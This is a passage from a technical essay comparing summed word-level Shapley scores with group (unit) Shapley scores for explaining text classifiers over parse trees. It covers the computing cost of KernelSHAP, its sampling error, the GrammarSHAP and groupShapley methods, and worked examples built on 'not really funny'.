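The requirement about length matters most here, because masking keeps the length fixed. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate, SLALOM, which gives each token a value and an importance, and outputs the average of the values weighted by importance. They prove that a transformer can represent any such formula. If all tokens have the same importance, the output is a plain average. In a text of ten tokens, each token then contributes a tenth of its value, so the output is additive. The theorem therefore doesn't show that words must interact in a masked text.

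Whether they do depends partly on the mask token. Suppose the output follows SLALOM, each word in "perfect perfect" has a value of 2.5, and the mask has a value of 0. If masks are as important as words, masking one word halves the output to 1.25, and the words don't interact. If masks have almost no importance, either word alone keeps the output close to 2.5, and the pair has a dividend of about −2.5. KernelSHAP gives each word about 1.25 in both cases, so with one word visible, its surrogate predicts the output correctly in the first case but predicts only about half of it in the second.

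Leemann and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial texts whose labels came from an additive rule. The words had known weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", and the texts averaged 15 words. On texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant regardless of the number of copies, while ordinary fully connected networks followed the additive rule fairly well. KernelSHAP's scores for "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones relative to its true weight, because when the output stays constant, efficiency requires each copy's score to shrink as the number of copies grows. This mismatch isn't a failure of KernelSHAP, since the scores reflected what the transformers computed rather than the rule behind their training data.

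For real text, they deleted up to ten random tokens from an input and used several explanations to predict the change in output. KernelSHAP and the other additive methods had similar errors. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best additive method, which suggests that much of the additive methods' error came from their additive form and not from poor estimates of the scores. But deleting tokens shortens the text, so SLALOM's advantage could be smaller when mask tokens replace the words.

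## What does the method cost to compute?

Nearly all of the computing time goes to running the classifier on partly hidden texts. The parser runs only once per sentence, and KernelSHAP's regression and the additions along the tree that turn its word scores into phrase scores take very little time by comparison.

### The cost of a 20-word sentence

A sentence of 20 words has 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets of words, so exact Shapley values take about a million runs of the classifier. KernelSHAP samples subsets instead. Its implementation in the widely used Python library SHAP takes 2n + 2,048 samples by default for n features. For 20 words that is 2,088 samples, or about 0.2% of all subsets.

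With mask tokens, 2,088 samples take 2,088 runs of the classifier. With 100 background texts, they take 208,800.

| Step | Work for a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|
| Parsing | one run of the parser |
| Model queries with mask tokens | 2,088 runs of the classifier |
| Model queries with 100 background texts | 208,800 runs of the classifier |
| Regression | on the order of a million multiplications |
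| Adding up the tree | 19 additions |

The figure for the regression follows from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), which gives the computation as proportional to mn² for m samples and n features. By a rough count, one run of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, takes nearly a billion multiplications on 20 tokens. A single query to the model therefore takes more computation than the whole regression, and KernelSHAP makes thousands of queries.

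A node with c parts needs c − 1 additions, so a whole tree needs one fewer addition than it has words, whatever its shape.

The default budget hardly grows with text length. A 200-word review gets 2,448 samples, about 12 per word, while the 20-word sentence gets 104 per word. For longer texts, the estimates are less precise and each run takes longer.

### A default setting that drops words

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP by default keeps only the top ten features and gives all the others a score of zero. This makes the explanation easier to read but doesn't save computing time, and it can distort phrase sums. In a 20-word sentence, at least ten words score zero regardless of how the model uses them.

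This does little harm if someone only wants to see the most important words, but a phrase made up of several weak words will get a sum of zero even if the words have a noticeable effect together. The scores still add up to v of the full text, so the error doesn't show at the root of the tree. Setting the number of features to the number of words avoids the problem.

Earlier versions could also drop words, because by default they selected features with a statistical criterion whenever the sample covered less than 20% of the possible subsets. This is the case for almost any text of more than about a dozen words.

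### The timing test

Mosca and colleagues compared the running time of Additive KernelSHAP with that of GrammarSHAP and PartitionSHAP. GrammarSHAP, their own method, hides the words of a constituent together. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's recommended method for text, scores groups of tokens in a binary tree.

The experiment used 20 randomly chosen texts, ten from IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, and ten from SST-2, a dataset of shorter passages from film reviews. The classifiers were two versions of DistilBERT, one trained for each dataset, with accuracies of 93.7% and 91.3%. Everything ran on one laptop with an AMD Ryzen 5 processor, an Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics card and 16 GB of memory.

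| Method | How it hides words | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | mask tokens | 2 s |
| GrammarSHAP | mask tokens | 183 s |
| Additive KernelSHAP | apparently background data | 3,554 s |

Additive KernelSHAP took about an hour per text, 19 times as long as GrammarSHAP. Additive KernelSHAP scores single words and adds up the scores, while GrammarSHAP groups the words first. The methods also differ in how they hide words, so the gap may not be due to the grouping alone. Mosca and colleagues credit mask tokens with making their explainer 60 times faster.

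If the same factor of 60 applied to Additive KernelSHAP, its time would fall from 3,554 seconds to about 59, roughly a third of GrammarSHAP's 183. This is only an inference, because the factor refers to the grouped explainer and may not carry over exactly, and the paper gives neither the number of background texts nor the number of sampled subsets. But in any version of KernelSHAP, the computing time for background data grows in proportion to the number of background texts, so most of the gap in the table probably comes from how words are hidden rather than from the summing.

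Even at 59 seconds, Additive KernelSHAP would be much slower than PartitionSHAP. The test covered only 20 texts, and the paper reports averages without any measure of spread. The long IMDb reviews may well account for most of the average. A fairer comparison would give all three methods mask tokens and report the number of model runs for each text.

### One grouping or a whole tree

Grouping could also save time by reducing the number of terms in the Shapley formula. Jullum and colleagues point out that the formula has 2^(M−1) terms for one of M features, but only 2^(G−1) for one of G groups. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms falls by a factor of 2^45, or more than ten trillion. Jullum and colleagues object to summed scores partly because they require computing the score of every individual feature, which grouping was supposed to avoid.

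This is a strong objection for a single grouping. Someone who only wants to compare the five sentences of a review can replace whole sentences with mask tokens and get exact scores from 32 runs, which takes far less computation than scoring every word.

A parse tree contains many groupings, though, and the lowest level consists of single words. A method that gives every level its own unit scores has to make the same word-level run as Additive KernelSHAP and then more runs for the levels above. How many more depends on the tree. Suppose each level of the 20-word sentence gets either the library's default budget or all possible subsets, whichever is smaller:

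- In a balanced binary tree, the levels have 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 units. The total is about 3,200 runs, one and a half times the cost of the word level alone.
- In a binary tree that adds one word at a time, the levels have 20, 19, 18 units and so on down to 1. The total is about 23,000 runs, eleven times the cost of the word level.

English sentences tend to fall in between. The estimated ratio of 183 to 59 seconds, about three, is consistent with this range.

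When word scores are calculated exactly, calculating exact unit scores directly requires no extra model outputs, because every set of visible phrases is also a set of visible words. For a 20-word sentence, the million outputs that give exact word scores already include every output needed for the unit scores. Summing saves much computation only when KernelSHAP samples, because the random word subsets usually show part of a phrase and hide the rest, so their outputs can't be reused to calculate unit scores directly.

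### Sampling error in a phrase sum

How much a phrase sum varies from run to run depends on the errors of its words and on whether those errors tend to go in the same direction:

Var[Φ̂(G)] = Σ Var[φ̂(i)] + 2 Σ Cov[φ̂(i), φ̂(j)],

where the first sum runs over the words in the phrase G, the second runs over all pairs of words in G, and the hats mark sampled estimates. The covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to be too high together and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

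The variance at the root is zero because the regression fixes the sum of the words' Shapley values. The covariances between words must therefore be negative overall, enough to cancel the individual variances. The fixed sum also makes the error of any phrase equal and opposite to the error of the rest of the sentence, so a phrase containing all but one word has the same variance as the omitted word.

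To see the effect of length, assume that every word of an n-word text has the same variance σ² and every pair of words has the same covariance. The constraint then makes each covariance −σ²/(n − 1), and the variance of a phrase with k words is

σ² × k(n − k)/(n − 1).

In the 20-word sentence, a two-word phrase has a standard error 1.4 times that of a single word. The ratio rises to 2.3 for a ten-word phrase, then falls to 1 for a 19-word phrase and to zero for the full sentence. Real texts are less regular, but this helps explain why Zafar and colleagues often found sentence rankings less stable than token rankings.

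The running example "not really funny" shows the errors. It has six partly hidden versions, and KernelSHAP needs all six to compute the exact scores. Suppose it samples only four: "not" alone, "really" alone, "really funny" and "not funny".

| Unit | Exact score | Score from four versions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| really | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| funny | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
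| really funny | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| not really funny | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The errors for "really" and "funny" partly cancel in the phrase's sum, leaving an error of +0.5. The error for "not", the only word outside the phrase, is −0.5.

A single run of KernelSHAP does not reveal these errors. One way to detect them is to repeat the whole calculation, but this is slow. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks, used 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP as a comparison. This took between 123 and 351 seconds on three tabular datasets, at the largest sample sizes the hardware allowed.

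Covert and Lee propose a cheaper way that uses the samples KernelSHAP draws anyway. It adapts easily to phrases:

1. Split the samples into batches of m subsets each.
2. Compute the word scores separately for each batch, and add them up for the phrase.
3. Take the variance of the phrase's sum across the batches.
4. Multiply it by m/N, where N is the total number of samples.

The last step works because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard error takes four times as many model runs. Covert and Lee observed this relationship in experiments but could prove it only for a modified version of KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* later proved it for the original version in the limit of many samples.

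The algorithm can use the same estimate to determine when to stop. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard error among the features is below a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. *Kernel SHAP* (Mayer and Watson, 2025) describes an R package that also samples until the standard errors are small enough. The package computes exact values by default for up to eight features, according to its manual, *kernelshap*. Both stopping rules apply to single features, so someone who needs precise phrase scores should also apply the test to the sums.

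### Estimators that need fewer runs

Most of the computation goes into querying the model, so researchers have looked for ways to get more precision from each query. The most effective way, and one of the simplest, is to pair each subset the algorithm draws with its complement, the text in which the visible and hidden words are swapped, and run the model on both. The four versions in the example above form two such pairs.

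Covert and Lee introduced this paired sampling and tested it on four tabular datasets. Without it, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, with an average of about nine times. Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the squared error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more in experiments that varied the sample size.

Pairing helps because it removes the errors caused by interactions between two words. *Shapley Values* proves that paired KernelSHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two words and the sample is varied enough to determine the coefficients. In "not really funny", all the errors in the table come from the dividend of −3 for the three words together. Without that dividend, the same four versions would give the exact scores.

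The SHAP library already uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same subset twice when the budget is large enough to cover all subsets of a given size. Musco and Witter improve on it by changing how often the algorithm draws subsets of each size. For 20 words, the Shapley kernel draws subsets with one visible word about five times as often as subsets with ten. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks every size equally often, then picks a random subset of that size and adjusts its weight in the regression to compensate. The method is named after leverage scores, which measure how much each data point matters for a regression.

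They tested the estimators on eight tabular datasets with tree-based models, for which another algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean error on three of the datasets with ten samples per feature. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and exact values, divided by the sum of the squared exact values.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP without pairing | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
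|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On average, Leverage SHAP halved the squared error of the library's version. The typical error of a score therefore falls by only about 30%, roughly the same as from doubling the number of samples. This is useful, but switching from 100 background texts to mask tokens cuts the number of runs by a factor of 100. Leverage SHAP's results may also differ for text classifiers, because words can interact differently from the inputs of a tree-based model.

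Musco and Witter also prove that Leverage SHAP finds an additive surrogate that fits the model almost as well as the best one, using a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This seems to contradict Jullum and colleagues, who wrote that the number of samples has to grow exponentially to keep the accuracy acceptable. However, the possible error in the scores depends on how well the best additive surrogate fits, and in the experiments the errors grew as that fit got worse. Texts whose words interact strongly therefore need more samples, and they are also the texts for which people most want phrase scores.

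Permutation sampling may be better than KernelSHAP for estimating phrase sums. It draws random orders of the words and averages each word's marginal contributions. In any order, the contributions of a phrase's words together include the full dividend of every interaction inside the phrase. Unlike with KernelSHAP, these interactions therefore cause no error in the sum, and only interactions between the phrase and the rest of the text do.

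*Shapley Values* shows the difference with nine players in three groups that don't interact with one another. Permutation sampling got all three group sums right from one ordering of the players and its reverse. KernelSHAP, with 100 subsets and their complements, estimated one group's sum at −0.94 when the exact value was about −0.80.

For a 20-word sentence, an order and its reverse take about 40 model runs, while a subset and its complement take two. In a test with ten players, *Shapley Values* found permutation sampling more precise per sample but KernelSHAP more precise per model run. The test covered single players, so it doesn't show which method is better for phrases. I suspect permutation sampling does better when most interactions stay within phrases, but it is poorly suited to a sentence in which "not" reverses the meaning of everything after it.

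*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the surrogate and reports more accurate Shapley values than KernelSHAP or permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that some other flexible surrogates can leave an error that more runs won't remove. This may happen when an estimator fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and returns the trees' Shapley values. KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP don't have this problem. The method in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) never draws the same subset twice. It performs about as well as an existing improved KernelSHAP, so its main benefit is better-founded error estimates.

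Another approach is to make each query faster. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) explain the answers that language models generate from documents with thousands of tokens. They speed up the model's computations, for example by reusing answers from earlier masked inputs as guesses for later ones, and report cutting the time for token scores from hours to minutes. They also score whole documents first, then only the sentences in important documents, and then only the words in important sentences. Additive KernelSHAP can't use this last shortcut because it needs a score for every word before it can fill in the tree.

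## When does the sum equal the score of the phrase taken as one unit?

Another way to score a phrase is to treat it as a single player, whose words always appear and disappear together. The Shapley value of that player is the phrase's unit score. In the running example "not really funny", the phrase "really funny" has a summed score of 2 and a unit score of 2.5.

To define the unit score, first divide the text into units so that each word belongs to exactly one. A unit can be a phrase or a single word. The unit score of a phrase P is

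Ψ(P) = Σ [ |A|! (g − |A| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(A ∪ P) − v(A) ],

where g is the number of units, the sum runs over all sets A of units other than P, and |A| is the number of units in A. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with units in place of words. The value function v is the same as before, but the formula only uses texts that show each unit whole or not at all.

Jullum and colleagues call this method groupShapley. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls the game among the units the "quotient game", a term from game theory, and the sum of the members' scores the "trivial group explainer".

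### How GrammarSHAP computes unit scores

GrammarSHAP works through the constituency tree one level at a time. Mosca and colleagues describe it as KernelSHAP with groups of tokens as its features:

1. Take the constituents at one level of the tree as the units.
2. Tell KernelSHAP which word positions belong to each unit.
3. Draw subsets of the units, and replace every word of a hidden unit.
4. Fit the additive surrogate with one coefficient per unit. The coefficients are the unit scores.
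5. Move up a level and start again.

At level 0 every unit is a single word, so GrammarSHAP and Additive KernelSHAP give the same scores if they hide words the same way. Above that level they differ, because GrammarSHAP doesn't reuse the scores from the level below.

At level 1 of the example, the units are "not" and "really funny". The only two partly hidden texts are "not" alone, with v = −1, and "really funny" alone, with v = 7. These values add up to 6, but the two coefficients have to add up to −3, so least squares lowers each by 4.5. The scores are −5.5 for "not" and 2.5 for "really funny".

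This calculation doesn't use the outputs for "funny" alone or for "not funny", because at level 1 KernelSHAP never includes "funny" without "really".

### Why one score is 2 and the other 2.5

To see where the difference comes from, we can list the orders in which the words can appear and add up what "really" and "funny" contribute in each:

| Order | Contribution of "really" plus "funny" |
|---|---|
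| really, funny, not | 7 |
| funny, really, not | 7 |
| not, really, funny | −2 |
| not, funny, really | −2 |
| really, not, funny | −2 |
| funny, not, really | 4 |

Averaging over all six orders gives the summed score, 2, while averaging over only the first four gives the unit score, 2.5. The difference comes entirely from the last two orders, where "not" arrives between the two words of the phrase. That can't happen when the words form one unit.

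Harsanyi dividends explain which interactions are responsible. In the sum, each word of a set T gets an equal share of m(T), so the phrase P gets

m(T) × |T ∩ P| / |T|,

where |T ∩ P| is the number of T's words that are in P. The unit score splits m(T) in the same way, but among units instead of words, so P gets

m(T) / u(T),

where u(T) is the number of units that contain at least one word of T. If T lies wholly inside P, both formulas give P the full dividend.

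For "really funny", the non-zero dividends contribute as follows:

| Words in T | m(T) | Share in the sum | Share in the unit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| really, funny | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| not, funny | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| not, really, funny | −3 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Total | | 2 | 2.5 |

The two scores differ only in how much of the last dividend, −3, they include. The sum includes two thirds of it because "really funny" has two of the three words, while the unit score includes half because the phrase is one of two units.

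Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call a mismatch between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores a "conflict of attributions". They trace it to interactions that include some but not all of the group's members. Such interactions can't cause the gap here, because the dividend responsible belongs to an interaction that includes the whole phrase.

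The difference comes from their definition of a group's score. They introduce the conflict by comparing two ways of dividing up the inputs, but their theorem is about a new score that counts only interactions containing the entire group. For "really funny" this score is 3 − 2 = 1. It leaves out the 4 that belongs to "funny" alone and the −3 from the interaction between "funny" and "not". The theorem is correct for that score, but it doesn't describe the gap between the sum and the score of the phrase taken as one unit.

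### When the two scores agree

The two formulas have several consequences, which I derive here rather than take from a published theorem.

If no interaction involves more than two words, the sum and the unit score agree for every phrase and every way of grouping the other words. Both include the full dividend of any pair inside the phrase and half the dividend of any pair with only one word in it. So in the example, even the large dividend of −6 for "not" and "funny" causes no gap.

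If each word outside the phrase remains a separate player, only sets with at least two words in the phrase and at least one outside can make the two scores differ. Suppose a set T has k words in the phrase and r outside. The sum gives the phrase k/(k + r) of T's dividend, while the unit score gives it 1/(1 + r). These fractions are equal only when k is 1 or r is 0.

| Words of T in the phrase | Single words of T outside | Share in the sum | Share in the unit score |
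|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The running example falls in the second row. The unit score's share is smaller by 1/6, so the gap is −3 × (−1/6) = 0.5.

If the other words also form phrases, the sum and the unit score can differ even for a set T with only one word in P. If T has one word in P and three in another phrase, P gets a quarter of T's dividend in the sum and half in the unit score. If T has two words in each phrase, P gets half in both.

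The length of a phrase therefore matters more in the sum. Suppose a four-word phrase has internal dividends that add up to 3, and all four words share a dividend of −5 with one word outside, perhaps a negation. The sum assigns the phrase four fifths of the −5, for a total of −1. The unit score assigns it half, for a total of 0.5. The sum would colour the phrase as negative and the unit score would colour it as positive, even though both use the same model and value function.

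There is a cheap way to look for such gaps. If we treat everything outside the phrase as one other unit, the unit score is

[ v(P) + v(full text) − v(text without P) ] / 2.

This calculation needs only two model outputs beyond those KernelSHAP's fit already requires, one with the phrase shown alone and one with only the phrase hidden. For "really funny" it gives (7 − 3 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If the result differs from the phrase's sum by more than the sampling error, at least one interaction across the phrase's boundary must involve three or more words. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no such interactions, because several can cancel out and because the test can't detect an interaction that involves equal numbers of words inside and outside the phrase.

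### The groupShapley theorem

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two scores are equal under two conditions:

- The model separates into a sum over the groups, with one function for each group that uses only the inputs in that group.
- The groups are statistically independent of one another.

They need the second condition because their value function averages over the likely values of the hidden inputs given the visible ones, and this averaging can create interactions between dependent groups.

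Under both conditions, the effect of revealing an input depends only on which other inputs in its group are visible. The inputs in a group therefore have the same Shapley values as in a game of their own, and by the efficiency property, these values add up to v of the group. Revealing the whole group at once also changes the output by v of the group, whatever else is visible, so the group's score as one unit equals the sum.

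In terms of dividends, the theorem covers the case where no interaction crosses a group boundary. Jullum and colleagues point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that real applications rarely meet them. The dividend formulas add a large class of cases, because an interaction between two inputs can cross a boundary without making the two scores differ.

The second condition isn't needed with mask tokens or independently drawn background words, since neither adds interactions between phrases. The theorem's conditions are therefore somewhat easier to meet for text than with the value function that Jullum and colleagues used. But the first condition still rules out any interaction between phrases, including the one between "not" and "really funny".

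### Three simulations

To see what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues ran three simulations with ten inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They tested two groupings, one with three groups of four, four and two inputs, and the other with five pairs. For each of 100 test cases, they calculated the absolute difference between each group's unit score and its summed score, then averaged these differences over the groups. They scaled the models' outputs to a standard deviation of 1 so that the differences would be comparable.

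The first two experiments each used three versions of a model: one without interactions, one with interactions between inputs in the same group, and one with interactions between inputs in different groups. All pairs of inputs had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. In the third experiment, the correlation within groups stayed at 0.87 while the correlation between groups varied.

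| Experiment | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weighted sum of inputs, plus products of two inputs | interactions between groups alone don't widen the gap, but correlation does |
| 2 | sum of cosines, plus non-linear terms in two inputs | similar without interactions between groups; with them, a large gap even at zero correlation |
| 3 | the versions from both experiments with interactions only inside groups | a small gap while the correlation between groups is low |

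The gap tended to be larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups add variance to the sums. Another possible reason, based on the dividend formulas, is that a larger group has more ways for two or more of its members to take part in an interaction with an outsider. In the third experiment, any increase in the correlation between groups widened the gap for the three groups, but only a strong correlation widened it for the five pairs.

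The results are boxplots on a logarithmic scale with no table of values, so the direction of each effect is easier to read than its size. The gaps are never exactly zero, even where the theorem applies, because the expected outputs are estimated from 1,000 random draws.

Experiment 1 fits the derivation above. Its interactions are products of two inputs with mean zero, so at zero correlation no dividend involves more than two inputs, and the sum should equal the score of the phrase taken as one unit.

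It is less obvious why correlation should matter in a model with no three-input interactions. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* gives a small example using the model x₂x₃, which does not depend on x₁. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are in one group and x₃ is in the other. All inputs have mean zero, x₁ and x₂ are correlated, and x₃ is independent of both.

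Suppose all three inputs equal 1 and that seeing x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.6. Then x₁ and x₃ together have a value of 0.6, because x₁ provides information about x₂. Once x₂ is known, that information adds nothing, so the three inputs have a joint dividend of −0.6. The sum for the first group is 0.4, and its unit score is 0.5. The gap of 0.1 is a sixth of 0.6, which matches the formulas. If we instead fill in x₂ without regard to x₁, the joint dividend disappears and both scores are 0.5.

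Experiment 2 is harder to explain. Its interaction terms have the form ab + ab² + a²b, so each involves only two inputs. With independent inputs, a model built from such terms has no dividends for sets of more than two inputs, so the two scores should be equal even if the pairs cross group boundaries. But Jullum and colleagues report a large gap between them.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the large gap in Experiment 2, because the version with the same terms inside groups behaved much like its linear counterpart. The code may have used a different formula from the published one. I would trust the derivation here, because the linearity axiom lets us check each term separately, and for a single term in two inputs from different groups, the summed score and the unit score are the same calculation. The gap is therefore poor evidence that interactions between two words in different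 phrases make the two scores differ.

### Unit scores change from level to level

The running example has the following scores at each level of its tree:

| Level | Summed scores | Unit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not −5, really 0.5, funny 1.5 | not −5, really 0.5, funny 1.5 |
| 1 | not −5, really funny 2 | not −5.5, really funny 2.5 |
| 2 | not really funny −3 | not really funny −3 |

Each row adds up to −3 with either method. But with unit scores, the parts of "really funny" add up to 2, while the phrase scores 2.5. The score of "not" also changes from −5 to −5.5, although only the grouping of the other two words has changed.

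The two levels are different games with different players, and the Shapley axioms don't require their scores to match, so a mismatch isn't an error in GrammarSHAP. Jullum and colleagues write that no grouping is the gold standard and that explaining a prediction with several groupings can be informative. But the changes are confusing for someone reading up a tree. A word that stays single while its neighbours merge can get a new score at every level, and the display doesn't show that the change comes from merges elsewhere in the sentence.

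*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), which proposes a way to find small sets of inputs that determine a prediction, shows that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose we merge some inputs into one and recompute the Shapley values. Merging doesn't change the prediction, so the total stays the same. If the other inputs keep their scores, the merged input's score must equal the sum of its members' scores. A method must therefore either give the group that sum or let the other inputs' scores depend on the grouping. The paper describes both outcomes as undesirable.

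A third possibility is to drop the requirement that the scores at each level add up to the total. We could compute each phrase's unit score while treating every other word as its own unit, so that a phrase has the same score at every level. "Really funny" would then score 2.5 and "not" would keep its −5, but level 1 would add up to −2.5 instead of −3. Game theorists have also studied this version of the group score. According to Jullum and colleagues, it is better suited to comparing one group with individual players than to comparing groups with each other.

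### Is there no reason to prefer the sum?

Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no reason to prefer" the sum, because it isn't a proper Shapley value and takes longer to compute. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas repeat in a later workshop paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, that sums of Shapley values are not, in general, Shapley values, and add that they know of no general result for computing one kind of score from the other. The dividend formulas don't provide one, since they require the dividends and not just the scores.

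Both objections assume that there is one grouping to explain, and in that case I find them convincing. With a parse tree, summing avoids the extra runs for the levels above the words, and it gives scores that agree from level to level. This agreement is a weaker advantage than it may appear, since the sums of random word scores would agree too.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a more principled case in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, which concerns the value of training data when several owners each contribute a batch and want to be paid for it. They show that unit scores allow what they call the shell company attack, in which an owner splits a batch among several subsidiaries and the total payment for the same data goes up.

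They prove that the trick works on average if the third difference of the expected performance is positive. In the simplest case this condition says that

U(3) − 3U(2) + 3U(1) − U(0) > 0,

where U(s) is the expected performance of a model trained on s data points. If the points are interchangeable, the left side is the dividend of three of them. This matches the derivation above, where three is the smallest number of players whose interaction can separate a unit score from a sum.

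Suppose a review contains three copies of "perfect", and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 2.5. Each copy has a Shapley value of about 0.83, so two copies sum to 1.67. If those two are treated as one unit, the unit is interchangeable with the third copy, and each gets 1.25. Grouping the pair therefore lowers its score by a quarter. For redundant words like these, the sum seems more sensible to me, since it gives two thirds of the credit to two of the three copies.

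Lee and colleagues then ask for a group score that satisfies versions of Shapley's four conditions and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires that a group's score not depend on how the rest of the data is divided. They prove that the sum of the members' Shapley values is the only such score. The main step is short:

1. When every group has one member, the first four conditions give the ordinary Shapley values.
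2. Now merge some members into a group P. By faithfulness, everyone outside P keeps their Shapley value.
3. By efficiency, the total is unchanged, so P gets what the others leave, which is the sum of its members' values.

This is the same dilemma as in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, except that here one of the two options is an axiom. Only the sum both keeps a node's score the same while other parts of the tree merge and makes the scores at each level add up to the prediction. Anyone who wants both properties therefore has a reason to prefer the sum, contrary to the claim that there is none.

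The theorem doesn't show that the sum describes how the model uses the phrase. Lee and colleagues also had to weaken the null player condition. In their version, a group is guaranteed a score of zero only if none of its members has any effect, alone or with others, so a group that has no effect as a whole can still get a non-zero score.

For example, suppose the tree groups "no less" together in the text "no less funny". Let v be 4 for "funny", −2 for "no funny", −2 for "less funny" and 4 for the full text, with 0 for any text without "funny". Showing or hiding "no less" as a whole never changes the output, so its unit score is 0 and "funny" gets the full 4. The word scores are 1 for "no", 1 for "less" and 2 for "funny", so the sum for "no less" is 2, half of the full text's output. The unit score is more useful to a reader who wants to know what the phrase does in this sentence.

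Splitting a phrase into more players can also change the sum, but not the unit score. If "funny" in "not really funny" counts as two subword pieces that have no effect without each other, "really funny" holds three of the four players, and its sum falls from 2 to 0.75. The unit score stays at 2.5 because the pieces always appear together. Grouping the rest of the text differently can change the unit score, but not the sum.

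In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) base their argument against summing on what happens when a variable with several categories is encoded as yes-or-no indicators. The score of the indicators taken as one unit equals the score the variable would have had without the encoding. The sum of their individual scores generally doesn't, and in a toy model it often had the opposite sign.

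They also measured the difference on census data, with a random forest that predicts income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. Summing the indicators instead of treating them as a unit changed the order of importance of the four variables in 10% of 5,000 randomly chosen cases, which suggests that the choice can matter on real data.

Their argument applies only partly to phrases. The indicators of one variable can't vary separately, since a married person can't also be single, so scoring them as separate players has little meaning. Subword pieces are similar, but the words of a phrase can often occur separately. "Funny" appears without "really" in many reviews, and a classifier may well respond to it the same way there.

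A phrase can act more like a single variable or more like a list of separate words, depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues propose measuring this, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the phrase's dividends, in absolute value, that comes from sets containing the whole phrase. In a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743. The arbitrary pair "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425.

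"Really funny" in the running example would score 5/12, or about 0.42, roughly the same as the arbitrary pair. The score is low mostly because of the 4 that belongs to "funny" alone and the interaction between "not" and "funny". A low score can therefore come from one word's strong individual effect rather than from a bad grouping. The measure also requires the dividends themselves, so Zheng and colleagues limited each sentence to ten selected words.

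## Can a sum of word scores show how the words interact?

A phrase's summed score includes the interactions between its words but can't show them. It includes the full Harsanyi dividend of every group of words within the phrase. But the scores of a phrase's parts always add up exactly to the phrase's score, so the tree doesn't separate these dividends from the rest of the score.

In the running example "not really funny", the words "really" and "funny" have a dividend of 3, and the summed score of "really funny" includes all of it. The obvious way to look for an interaction in a tree is to subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the phrase. With summed scores, the result is 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and it is 0 for any phrase and any model. If the scores are instead the model's outputs when it is shown only the phrase or only one of its words, the result is 7 − 0 − 4 = 3.

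### Three models with the same tree

No calculation can recover the interactions from the word scores alone, because models with very different interactions can have identical scores. Model A below is the running example. Model B adds a fixed amount for each word. In model C, "really" and "funny" partly cancel each other.

| Visible words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −5 | −5 |
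| really | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| funny | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| not, really | −1 | −4.5 | −3 |
| not, funny | −3 | −3.5 | −2 |
| really, funny | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| not, really, funny | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Dividend of "really" and "funny" | 3 | 0 | −3 |

In all three models, the word scores are −5 for "not", 0.5 for "really" and 1.5 for "funny". In model B these are the fixed amounts. In model C the only interaction is the −3 between "really" and "funny", which lowers each word's own value by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5 and from 3 to 1.5. Every phrase in every possible tree therefore has the same sum in all three models, so the tree doesn't show whether "really" and "funny" interact or, if they do, whether they strengthen or weaken each other.

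Model B is also the additive surrogate that KernelSHAP fits to model A, so explaining either model would produce the same tree.

The same construction works for any text. Choose any dividends at all for the sets of two or more words, then set the dividend of each single word to

m({i}) = φ(i) − Σ m(T)/|T|,

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain word i and at least one other word. The Shapley values then come out as φ(i) regardless of the choices. So any pattern of interactions is compatible with any word scores.

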